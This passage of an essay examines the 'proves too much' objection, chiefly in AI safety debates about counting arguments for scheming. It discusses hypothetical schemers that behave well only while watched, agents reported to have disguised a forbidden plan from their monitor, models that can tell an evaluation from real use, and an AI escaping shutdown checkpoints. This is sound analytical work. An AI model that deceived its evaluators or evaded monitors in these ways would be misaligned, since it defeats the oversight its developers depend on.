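This is fair, but networks have done well on new examples in many tasks, which is more like learning that Bob ignores the numbers nearly everywhere. Carlsmith argues more persuasively that the parallel would be much stronger if somebody could name a property that training favors and schemers lack. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but schemers might be simple too.

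Another reader, who admitted not knowing the history well, suspected that early networks did overfit until researchers found ways to prevent it. On this view, we should expect scheming to be a problem at first too, and we may not get many chances to solve it. This suspicion has some support. Belrose and Pope themselves say that people used to expect any network with more adjustable numbers than training examples to overfit. Carlsmith also mentions a pattern in which a network gets all its training examples right but does badly on new ones until it is trained further. So it was reasonable to worry about overfitting. However, making networks wider also tends to help, whereas counting would lead you to make them narrower.

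A third reply is that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Training adjusts the numbers in a network, and many settings of those numbers can give the same simple function. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a and then by b, where a and b can each be 0 or 1. It can compute only two functions, "always 0" and "repeat the input", but three of the four settings give "always 0". Counting settings therefore favors the simpler function. Addition is also simple, since a program for it takes a few lines, whereas a list of arbitrary answers to all 100 million problems takes about 179 megabytes. A count that favors short descriptions would predict that networks learn to add.

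Steven Byrnes, commenting on the essay, argued that such a count still favors bad goals. If a system stores its goal as 100 binary digits, and 60 of them must have particular values to specify "helpfulness", then only one in 2⁶⁰ of the possible strings specifies helpfulness. Nearly all the strings that specify a goal specify some other goal.

A reader who disagreed asked what counting adds once each possible goal is weighted by its simplicity. If a biased coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but you can still be confident that the true value is near 0.6. The reader's point seems right, so the dispute is about which goals training produces easily, and counting can't settle that. Carlsmith guesses that schemers can have simpler goals, but that the extra reasoning they have to do outweighs this advantage.

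A more serious weakness of the parallel is that a goal is different from a pattern of answers. Developers can detect overfitting because the network gives wrong answers on new examples, but a capable schemer gives right answers on them for as long as it thinks it is being trained or tested. Byrnes pointed out that every goal is compatible with the training data for such a system, because giving the right answers for now is the best way to pursue any of them. We should therefore expect good results on new examples whether or not the system is scheming. One reader who had given the essay a "very grudging +9" for its comparison with overfitting lowered this to +1 because of Byrnes's comment.

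Belrose and Pope anticipated that people would distinguish goals from behaviour. They answered that a system has no inner goal separate from its behaviour, and that talking about its goal is just a way of describing what it does. Carlsmith disagreed, giving the example that he might buy a ticket to New York because he wants to go there, in which case his goal explains the purchase. But he accepted that scheming would be a much stranger idea if AI systems had goals only in a loose sense. How far future systems will plan as he does is an open question, and the behaviour of networks that add numbers is poor evidence for answering it.

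Some evidence about simple goals comes from a system that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Putting the coin in random places in a few percent of the training levels fixed this. A reader took the result to show that training doesn't choose at random among all the goals that fit the data. That conclusion is true of this system, but Byrnes replied that such systems are far from able to scheme.

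### Bertrand's paradox

In May 2026, a writer on a discussion forum attacked counting arguments with a puzzle named after the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. The puzzle starts with an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on a circle. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle.

| How you pick the chord | When it is longer than a side | Probability |
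| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick two random points on the circle and join them. | If the triangle has a corner at one point, the other is on the arc between the two opposite corners. | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius. | The point is on the inner half of the radius. | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle and make it the middle of the chord. | The point is inside a circle half as wide, which has a quarter of the area. | 1/4 |

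Each of the three methods treats some set of possibilities as equally likely, but they give different answers. The writer concluded that a "random" chord has no definite meaning until you know how it is picked. Similarly, counting goals is only one of many ways to describe the AI systems that training might produce, and it may distort the proportions, as some maps make Greenland look almost as big as Africa.

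One reader objected that this criticism proves too much. Whenever we reason about a new situation, we have to divide up the possibilities somehow, and we could always have divided them differently. If that were enough to discredit an estimate, nobody could estimate the probability of anything new.

The objection works against a complete ban on the principle of indifference. Carlsmith had made a similar point in his reply to Belrose and Pope. If you know only that one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, it is sensible to think that any particular resident probably isn't, even though nobody designed murders to be random. But people are the obvious unit to count in that case, because a single person committed the murder, and possible goals have no obvious unit. You could count all the goals that anybody can describe, all the network settings that lead to each goal, or just a few broad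 types of goal.

The writer replied with the narrower claim that counting gives some evidence but is a poor basis for a confident prediction. Another reader answered that friendly goals make up a tiny share of the possibilities on almost any way of counting. The writer called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and offered a parallel from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, since most would make blobs of brain. Yet evolution produced plenty of intelligent animals with legs, because legs are useful. We need to know what training selects for, and we can't learn that from the number of possible goals.

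### How far one failure should lower trust

Suppose, for illustration, that you are 80% sure that training usually produces whichever kind of network is more numerous. You think networks have a 10% chance of doing well on new examples if this is true, and an 80% chance if it is false. Then you find out that they do well.

Out of 100 cases like this, counting would track training in 80, and networks would do well in 8 of those. It wouldn't track training in the other 20, and networks would do well in 16 of those. They do well in 24 cases altogether, and counting tracks training in 8 of the 24. So your trust in counting should fall from 80% to a third:

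(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.08 / 0.24 = 1/3

That is a big drop from a single observation, but it doesn't take your trust to zero.

The calculation also assumes that counting works for goals exactly when it works for answers to new examples, but it might work for only one of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that this assumption holds, and that otherwise the result about new examples is no evidence about goals. Your trust in counting for goals should then fall only to 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 0.8, or about 57%.

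Suppose you think scheming is 60% likely if counting arguments work for AI goals and 10% likely if they don't.

| How the two cases are related | Trust in counting for goals | Probability of scheming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They stand or fall together. | 33% | 27% |
| There is a 50% chance that they stand or fall together. | 57% | 38% |
| They have nothing to do with each other. | 80% | 50% |

The 10% figure matters too. Someone who counts in a way that favors simple functions expects networks to do well on new examples. If they give good results an 80% chance whether or not counting works, seeing good results should not change how much they trust counting.

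Similarly, someone who gave overfitting "substantial weight" of, say, 30% should not be very surprised when it doesn't happen. Because the hazy argument supports only a modest probability like this, one failure is weak evidence against it. But for the same reason, it gives only limited support to the view that scheming is nearly certain.

The parallel alone can't justify the 0.1% that Belrose and Pope suggest. In the example, even somebody who was sure that scheming couldn't happen if counting failed would still have to give scheming a probability of 20%. To get to 0.1%, Belrose and Pope need evidence that training works against schemers, and they offer two arguments. The first is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically on subtle signs that it can escape. The second is that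 scheming needs long chains of reasoning, which would be hard to fit into a network. These arguments are better than the parallel because they are about how training works, but a system that can write its reasoning down may not have to fit all of it into the network at once.

### A proof that learning is impossible

A single parallel argument with true premises and a false conclusion is enough to refute a proof, but not an argument that claims only a probability. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that creating an AI system with human-like cognition by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow astronomically as situations become more complicated. They conclude that any system people build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

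They imagine an engineer who can collect perfect examples of situations and of how humans behave in them. The engineer's task is to find a program of limited size that is slightly better than chance at behaving like a human. If people might respond to a situation in 4 out of 1,000 possible ways, for example, a program that picks at random will seem human 0.4% of the time, and the engineer has to beat that by a margin that doesn't shrink too fast in more complicated situations. The proof goes roughly like this:

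1. Suppose that some fast method can learn to do this.
2. Take a source of data with a promise attached. Either some small program predicts the data perfectly, or no small program does noticeably better than chance.
3. Let the method learn from this data, and test the resulting program on fresh data. If it beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If it keeps failing, there probably isn't one.
4. This would be a fast way of telling the two cases apart, and an earlier theorem implies that there is none, given standard assumptions such as that P differs from NP.
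5. So there is no such method.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the same proof would work for ImageNet, a collection of labelled images, if we replace situations with images and behaviour with labels. But programs have learned to label those images. For readers who think the programs might have done so even though the problem is intractable, he adds the easier example of learning to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than average grey. The same proof would show that this is intractable too.

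Guerzhoy also identifies the flaw, which is that the method in step 1 has to work only on human behaviour, but step 3 uses it on data of any kind. A method might be very good at learning what people do and still be useless on the data in step 3. The proof would be valid for a method that could learn from any data, but computer scientists already knew that no fast method can do that.

Van Rooij and colleagues restrict the data to what a fast program can generate, and Guerzhoy reports that they consider this restriction significant. He answers that it is far too weak, because a fast program can also scramble its inputs with a cryptographic function designed to make the result unpredictable, and nobody has shown that human behaviour resembles that. People can encrypt messages with a secret key themselves, but failing to predict the result doesn't make a system any less human-like.

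Van Rooij and colleagues anticipated the objection that AI systems obviously work. They argue that these systems seem human-like only in undemanding tests, and that more rigorous tests have shown otherwise. They accept that very simple cases may be solvable in practice. They also apply their result to perception, so they could accept part of the consequence by saying that labelling ImageNet is much easier than seeing as humans do. This is reasonable for ImageNet, but it doesn't work for averaging the brightness of an image, because a program can solve that task completely, however big the image is.

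Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is feasible. A later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), adds an argument against claims of intractability in general. Humans arose through a physical process, so if no fast process can produce beings that use language, either P equals NP or we resulted from an exponentially unlikely accident. This argument has less force against van Rooij and colleagues, whose theorem is about learning from examples of human behaviour, because evolution produced humans without such examples.

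The proof and the strict counting argument have a similar flaw. Some sources of data are impossible to learn from quickly, but human behaviour isn't an arbitrary source of data. Likewise, most imaginable goals may be bad, but training doesn't pick goals at random.

### Newer evidence about scheming

A conclusion can still be true when an argument for it fails, and other evidence can even make it more probable. Carlsmith's 25% estimate for scheming applies only to systems that pursue goals and understand their own training. Suppose that in 2023 you thought there was a 40% chance that developers would build such systems, and ignored scheming by any others. Your overall probability of scheming was then 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%. Since then, you have lowered the 25% to 15% because of the objections to counting, and raised the 40% to 80% because of progress in AI. Your overall probability is now 0.8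 × 0.15, or 12%, which is higher than before even though you trust the counting argument less.

Some recent evidence does suggest this. According to AAP's release, some models can now tell an evaluation from real use. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a few agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past their monitor.

Neither finding shows that a model is scheming in Carlsmith's sense. The agents were trying to get a better score on their current task, and he points out that a system that wants only reward may also deceive people to get it. But the agents' behaviour makes it more plausible that developers might accidentally reward deception, as a reader who thought the counting argument was weak suggested. If a system gets better marks when it hides its mistakes, training will tend to make it better at hiding them. This argument doesn't depend on how many goals are possible. Developers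 can test it by training two copies of a model, one with a grader that misses hidden mistakes and one with a grader that catches them, and comparing how honest the copies are on other tasks.

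## How the objection is misused and why it may fail to persuade

Chris Leong, commenting on Alexander's post *Proving Too Much*, warned that this objection makes it far too easy to attack a straw man. It takes only seconds to think of a parallel, and almost any sentence has a silly consequence if you read it literally enough.

### Careless wording and rough tendencies

Steven Pinker once wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer is straightforward: "don't build one." You could answer that this proves too much, because nobody had to build nuclear weapons either, so by the same reasoning they were never a threat.

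That is a fair reply to the sentence, but the argument has a better version. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) collected remarks like Pinker's from the popular media and wrote out the reasoning behind them. In their version, a superintelligence can threaten humanity only if people build it, let it control the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and then fail to shut it down. People can intervene at each of these checkpoints.

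Nuclear weapons don't refute this version. People built them, but nobody has used one in a war since 1945, so people did stop at a later checkpoint. Swoboda and colleagues answer the argument by doubting that the later checkpoints would help, because a superintelligence could probably acquire resources by itself and persuade people to do what it wants.

You can correct this misuse by writing down the best version of the argument you can think of, asking the other person whether they accept it, and only then looking for a parallel.

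There are limits to how much a critic should repair an opponent's argument, though. Swoboda and colleagues also discuss the argument that we needn't spend much on studying AI takeover, because AI is dangerous only through human failings such as carelessness and malice, which we should be reducing anyway. They suggest a counterexample in which researchers working separately all behave sensibly, but their results are dangerous in combination. A defender can reply that failing to coordinate is also a human failing. But if the term is that broad, every harm from any technology comes from human failings, and the argument is no longer useful for deciding what to do.

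People also misuse the objection when they treat a claim about a tendency as a rule without exceptions. One of Alexander's readers imagined a father who tells his daughter that her boyfriend is a bad influence because he is a criminal. She replies that this proves too much, since Martin Luther King was a criminal and wouldn't have been a bad influence. Another reader defended the father. If 40% of criminals are bad influences, compared with 5% of other people, the boyfriend's record makes him eight times as likely to be one, and one exception like King hardly changes that. The daughter would do better to explain what her boyfriend did. If he broke an unjust law to protest against it, a figure based mostly on thieves doesn't apply to him.

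People make the daughter's mistake about AI as well. Critics often say that talk of human extinction distracts politicians from the harm AI does today. Somebody might object that, by this reasoning, nobody could worry about climate change and air pollution at the same time. But the critics need only claim that one worry tends to crowd out the other, which can be true even if some people manage both. A better reply would test whether this tendency exists. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that interest in AI ethics grew or held steady while extinction got more attention. They accept that there may be some distraction, but find the critics' claim largely unsupported.

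### Consequences that only one side finds absurd

Suppose somebody proposes that companies shouldn't release an AI system until they have proved that it can't do serious harm. An opponent says this proves too much, because it would have kept every popular chatbot off the market. The objection may not persuade the proposer, who may well think those chatbots shouldn't have been released.

To repair this objection, the opponent needs a consequence that the proposer also rejects. For example, the same rule would stop a hospital from using a program that reads X-rays better than its radiologists do, because nobody can prove that the program will never miss a tumour. The proposer probably doesn't want that, and if he doesn't, he has to say which harms the proof must rule out. They can then discuss that more specific question instead of whether chatbots were a mistake.

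This happened in the comments under Alexander's post. A reader called Gilbert used a parallel that ended in the supposedly absurd conclusion that something is wrong with private property, because a rich man can leave a destitute woman with no choice except prostitution or death. A Marxist replied that communists had been saying that for a couple of centuries. Gilbert conceded that the parallel didn't work on Marxists, since the person making the original argument has to reject the consequence. He added that most people who argue for slavery, the subject of his example, aren't Marxists.

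This is a good rule for conversations, but it is a little too strict as a rule about evidence. If somebody accepts a plainly false consequence, the objection still gives everybody else a reason to reject the argument. People misuse the objection when they call a consequence absurd and their only evidence against it is that their side dislikes it.

### Replies that work against anything

Eliezer Yudkowsky once told his mother that experts who say they are 99% confident are right only about 70% of the time. He quickly added that she should apply this to everybody, including herself, and not just to people she disagreed with. She brushed aside the caveat and said the finding was great and she would use it all the time.

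*Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an acquaintance who learned from him that clever people are good at finding excuses for what they already believe. The next time Yudkowsky said something the man didn't like, the man accused him of being a sophisticated arguer, without pointing to any flaw in the argument. Yudkowsky calls this a fully general counterargument, a reply that can be used against any argument, good or bad. He cites research by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge which found that people who know more about politics are more prone to this kind of one-sided criticism, because they know more that they can use against views they dislike.

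Nearly anybody can be accused of bias. In an episode of the SSC Podcast (2019), Alexander points out that a critic could call him a conservative because he is a well-off straight white man, or a liberal because he is an atheist psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. People can also say that a researcher who warns about AI wants to make his work sound important, and that one who reassures us owns shares in an AI company. The proves-too-much objection answers such accusations, because if a possible motive were enough to dismiss somebody's opinion about AI, we would have to dismiss everyone's, including the accuser's.

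People can also misuse the proves-too-much objection. A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* observed that some knowledge is easier to abuse than other knowledge. You can always think of a bias to accuse your opponent of, but it is hard to see how you could use mathematics like that. How easily the proves-too-much objection can be abused depends on how much work the objector does. Anybody can say "that proves too much", but it is much harder to produce a parallel argument that uses the same reasoning, has true premises and reaches a false conclusion, and it is impossible if the target argument is sound.

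The remedy, then, is to require anyone who raises the objection to give the parallel case. Someone who tends to raise it against every argument for slowing down AI, for example, should also try it on a favourite argument for going faster. If they find fatal parallels for every argument on one side and none on the other, they have probably stopped looking carefully.

Alexander describes a related fault, the isolated demand for rigor, which means holding other people's claims to a standard you don't apply to your own. His example in Slate Star Codex's *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014) is Heraclitus, the Greek philosopher who said nobody can step in the same river twice because it is always changing. Alexander imagines him as a cattle rustler in the Old West. Whenever a rancher catches him, Heraclitus says that identity doesn't exist, so the cow can't belong to the rancher. But when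 he deposits his profits at the bank, he expects the banker to remember whose money it is.

Alexander also imagines a Science Czar who reviews research on the minimum wage. When economists find that it helps the economy, he asks for a stricter test of statistical significance. They pass it, and he asks for a randomized trial. Every country in the world splits itself in half for ten years to run one, and the result is the same. He then worries that other teams may have run the same trial without publishing it. Each demand is reasonable, but he accepts a statistically insignificant trend in the other direction, found at six restaurants in Ohio, as enough to settle the question.

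Accusing somebody of making an isolated demand often amounts to objecting that their standard proves too much. The journalist Matt Yglesias argued against humanitarian air strikes on the grounds that the money would do more good preventing malaria. Alexander answered that no government programme could pass that test, and that Yglesias presumably didn't want to close public television to buy mosquito nets.

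Someone who demands a high standard of rigor isn't always singling out one argument. Alexander doesn't object to Cosma Shalizi's doubts about the statistics behind IQ, because Shalizi finds everything insufficiently rigorous. A standard can also reasonably depend on the consequences of being wrong, so it makes sense to demand more evidence for a technique meant to contain a dangerous AI system than for a spam filter.

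Demanding stronger evidence is unfair when the stakes are the same and only the side the evidence supports has changed. For example, a critic of debate between AI systems might dismiss encouraging experiments because they used only a few pairs of models, then cite Guan and Hou's failure with tiny models as proof that debate doesn't work. The critic can avoid this by deciding how many models an experiment needs, and how capable they must be, before seeing which side the result supports.

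### What Alexander's readers got right

Gilbert's main criticism of the proves-too-much objection was that it always relies on an analogy. People can usually argue about whether an analogy fits, so he thought the objection was very often a disguised way of assuming what you want to prove.

Alexander agreed that one can always criticise the analogy, but replied that the analogy is often much clearer than the original question. In his Bigfoot example, he kept the whole argument and changed one word. His reply seems right, because an objector who changes only the subject leaves little room to argue about whether the analogy fits. Gilbert's complaint is fairer when the objector also has to guess the other person's reasoning.

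One reader, Deiseach, questioned the Bigfoot parallel. She argued that people can test supposed Bigfoot hair and footprints but can't do anything similar for God. But those tests only discredit particular pieces of evidence. A thousand fake footprints wouldn't prove that there is no Bigfoot, so the parallel still holds.

Gilbert also said that you can often turn the objection on itself. His best example comes from a lawsuit about Proposition 8, California's ban on same-sex marriage. Some people thought a gay judge shouldn't hear the case because he had an interest in the result, and the objection was that straight people have an interest too, so no judge could hear it. Gilbert answered that the same reasoning would also let a judge rule on the taxes of a company whose shares she owned, because every citizen has an interest in how much tax the company pays, and disqualifying everyone with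 an interest would leave almost no judges.

Suppose the company is disputing a tax bill of $150 million. If it has to pay, a judge who owns 1% of the company stands to lose about $1.5 million, while a judge who owns no shares stands to gain about a dollar if there are 150 million taxpayers. Both judges have an interest in the case, but only the shareholder's is large enough to worry about. Likewise, the objection about straight judges works only if their interest in the case was about as strong as a gay judge's, which Gilbert denied.

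Alexander had noticed the same flaw and left it as a puzzle for his readers. One reader posted nearly the same answer in code to avoid spoiling it for the others.

The example shows that an objector can commit the fallacy he is complaining about. It doesn't discredit the objection in general. Gilbert's reply was itself a proves-too-much objection, and it worked because his parallel was good. Nobody managed to rebut the Bigfoot example in the same way.

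A reader called komponisto complained instead that the tactic often felt like an attempt to embarrass the opponent for not having made an argument airtight, rather than to understand the argument. The opponent usually answers with a subtle distinction, which sounds to an audience like an excuse even when it is correct.

One of Alexander's own examples suggests that komponisto had a point. Alexander had read an argument against abortion, much like Gensler's, based on the claim that a person can't will that their mother had aborted them. He says he answered it in five seconds. If he had been conceived through rape, he couldn't will that a policeman had prevented the rape, but it doesn't follow that policemen have no right to prevent rape.

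Another reader, David Schaengold, thought the argument was stronger than this made it look. He said that to will that your mother had aborted you is to will your own destruction, whereas the circumstances of your conception are connected with your existence only by accident. A third reader replied that this was a new argument, not a defence of the old one. Both seem to be right. Alexander had refuted the argument as written, but he couldn't find out in five seconds how its supporters would respond.

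Alexander values the objection's speed because, in a debate with three-minute turns, a debater can win with a bad argument if rebutting it takes four minutes. But an unfair proves-too-much objection has the same advantage. Anyone can say in five seconds that corporations haven't destroyed the world, but a good answer takes longer because it has to explain how AI differs from corporations in speed, copying and dependence on staff. An objector who wants to know whether the answer is good has to hear all of it.

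### When the comparison sounds like an insult

A reader called Alex liked the tactic but found that people struggled to grasp it, and illustrated this with an imaginary conversation. One person says that slavery is wrong because some masters beat their slaves. The other replies that this proves too much, because domestic violence would then make marriage wrong too. The first person is outraged at the comparison of slavery to marriage.

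The second person claims only that marriage and slavery can both involve beatings, and that this alone doesn't condemn an institution. But somebody who hears the two words together may think the second person is saying that marriage is like slavery in other ways too.

The angry person could have answered well by explaining, as another reader, Faul Sname, did, that slavery is wrong because slaves can't leave, whereas somebody with an abusive spouse can. (Some can't, and we think that is terrible too, which fits the explanation.) This answer accepts that the original argument was incomplete and supplies the missing part. In Alex's version, nobody gives such an answer. The second person could have made it easier to give by first saying that slavery is obviously wrong and that the question is why.

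Persuasion researchers call this kind of comparison a rebuttal analogy. Whaley argues in *Perceptions of rebuttal analogy* that people use it both to refute a claim and to attack the person who made it, because it suggests that the claim is stupid as well as wrong. In one of his examples, a sociologist says that the public overestimates the insanity defence because the press covers a few outrageous cases. A psychiatrist replies that this is like saying leaks at nuclear plants aren't very serious because they don't happen very often. But the sociologist had said that such cases were unrepresentative, not that they weren't serious.

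Two experiments suggest that audiences think less of people who argue like this. In *Evaluations of Rebuttal Analogy Users* (1998), participants read one of four messages that contained a rebuttal analogy, or a version of the same message that made the point without one. They judged the communicator who used the analogy to be less ethical and less competent. *Rebuttal analogy in persuasive messages* (Whaley and Wagner, 2000) used the same kind of design. Participants found the communicator who used the analogy less likable, but the two groups' attitudes to the messages did not differ significantly.

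That last result doesn't support the idea that a striking comparison wins people over, though an experiment can easily miss a small effect, whether helpful or harmful. *Toward a comprehensive model of analogy in persuasion* tested analogies that explain instead of attack. In that study, 140 undergraduates read six arguments about the side effects of the AIDS drug AZT, with no analogies or with two, four or six added, and the study reports nonsignificant findings.

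The proves-too-much objection differs somewhat from a rebuttal analogy because a careful objector also says which premise the two cases share. Naming that premise may make the objection sound less like mockery, and choosing a less ridiculous parallel probably helps too.

### When the conclusion is unwelcome

The objection asks people to judge two arguments by their reasoning and ignore how they feel about the conclusions. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, found that people have trouble doing this even when the subject is cigarettes. These are two of the arguments they used, slightly reworded:

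| Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing addictive is cheap. | No cigarette is cheap. |
| Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some addictive things are cheap. |
| So some addictive things aren't cigarettes. | So some cigarettes aren't addictive. |

The two arguments have the same form, and both are invalid. The premises on the left could all be true even if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette, and the conclusion would then be false.

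Evans and colleagues ran three experiments with students in Plymouth. In the first, 24 students each solved four problems on different topics, mostly by reading a passage of about 80 words and saying whether a conclusion followed from it. In the second, some of the 64 students saw only the premises instead of a full passage. In the third, the instructions to 32 students stressed that they should answer yes only if the conclusion followed logically. The table gives the percentage of conclusions that students accepted.

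| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

The last two columns show why a parallel may fail to persuade. In the first experiment, 92% of students accepted the invalid argument when they liked its conclusion, and 8% accepted an argument of the same form when they didn't. A listener can respond to a proves-too-much objection in the same way, rejecting the parallel argument because its conclusion is silly and accepting the target argument because its conclusion sounds right, without noticing that the reasoning is the same.

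However, Evans and colleagues didn't put the two arguments side by side or tell anyone that they had the same form. The objector does both, which might help a lot.

Most of the students were asked to explain their answers, and 48 did so in the second experiment. For the valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, 24 of the 25 who mentioned both premises got the right answer, compared with 5 of the 23 who didn't. Some students may have thought of the premises only to justify an answer they had already given. Still, it seems sensible to write out the premises of both arguments before saying anything about the conclusions.

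People may also be better at logic than these results suggest. In the first experiment, students seemed unable to tell valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusion was believable, since they accepted 92% of both. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and concluded that a believable conclusion generally makes people more willing to accept an argument but doesn't impair their ability to tell whether it is valid.

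For example, suppose somebody accepts 50% of valid arguments and 16% of invalid ones when the conclusions are unbelievable. If believable conclusions make him much more lenient but no worse at logic, he might accept 98% of the valid ones and 84% of the invalid ones. The gap shrinks from 34 points to 14 only because he now accepts nearly everything. Trippas and colleagues found that individuals differ, so this won't be true of everybody. But the example suggests that a listener who likes the target argument's conclusion can often still see a flaw in the reasoning, if the objector makes it obvious enough.

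Language models have a similar weakness, according to *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, so having an AI judge such disputes won't necessarily solve the problem.

None of these experiments tested debates about AI safety. The participants judged short messages, or syllogisms about things like cigarettes and police dogs, and most probably didn't care much about the conclusions. People who have spent years on AI safety care a great deal. They have also had more practice with arguments, which could make them better at spotting bad ones or at making excuses for them.

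### When people want to see the faulty step

Some listeners accept the parallel but remain unmoved because they want to know what is wrong with the argument. This is more reasonable if they are able to find out. Alexander mentions the McGrews, who used probability theory to argue for the truth of the Gospels. He says that if he had known nothing about probability, he would have checked whether the same calculation worked equally well for Mormonism. That is a good test for someone who can't follow the mathematics, but anyone who can may reasonably ask which number is wrong.

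An objector who has a guess about which step is faulty should offer it, and say that it is a guess. If the guess is wrong, the parallel still shows that the argument has a mistake somewhere. In the conversation about slavery, saying "being able to leave matters" would probably have persuaded more people than the comparison with marriage did.

### The same objection written twice

Suppose some developers hired skilled testers, who spent three months trying to make a new model do something dangerous. The testers failed, and the developers want to release the model. Here is a bad objection:

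> So a few people poked at it for three months and now it's safe? By that logic Windows has never had a security hole. Be serious.

The developers never said that testing finds everything, so they can dismiss this as a straw man. They can also say that a language model isn't an operating system. The objector has insulted the testers and hasn't said what would change her mind, so nobody has a reason to continue the conversation. Here is a better version:

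> You expect the model to be safe because good testers couldn't make it do anything dangerous. I think you're assuming that testers like these would almost certainly have found any serious fault. If careful testing were generally that reliable, serious security holes would hardly ever turn up in software that skilled people had already tested, but they often do. Is there a reason your tests would be more reliable than software testing? You could check by planting twenty serious faults in copies of the model and giving the copies to testers who don't know what to look for. If they find at least nineteen, I'll drop the objection.

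This version states the premise as a tendency, and the developers also know that the unwanted consequence is false. It doesn't suggest that anybody is stupid. It also gives the developers several ways to answer. They might say she has misunderstood them, and that they are relying on a monitor to catch whatever the testers missed. They might explain why faults in a model are easier to find than holes in software. Or they might run the experiment.

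Suppose they run it, and the testers find nineteen of the twenty faults. If real faults are about as hard to find as planted ones, the testers miss about one in twenty. Say there was a 30% chance beforehand that the model had one serious fault. Since the testers found nothing, that chance is now about 2%:

(0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7) = 0.015 / 0.715 ≈ 0.02

The objector might now say that a scheming model would hide its faults on purpose, so real faults could be harder to find than planted ones. That is a good point, and the developers could respond by training some of the copies to hide their faults. But it is a new objection, and she should first admit that the developers have answered the old one, since she said that nineteen would be enough.
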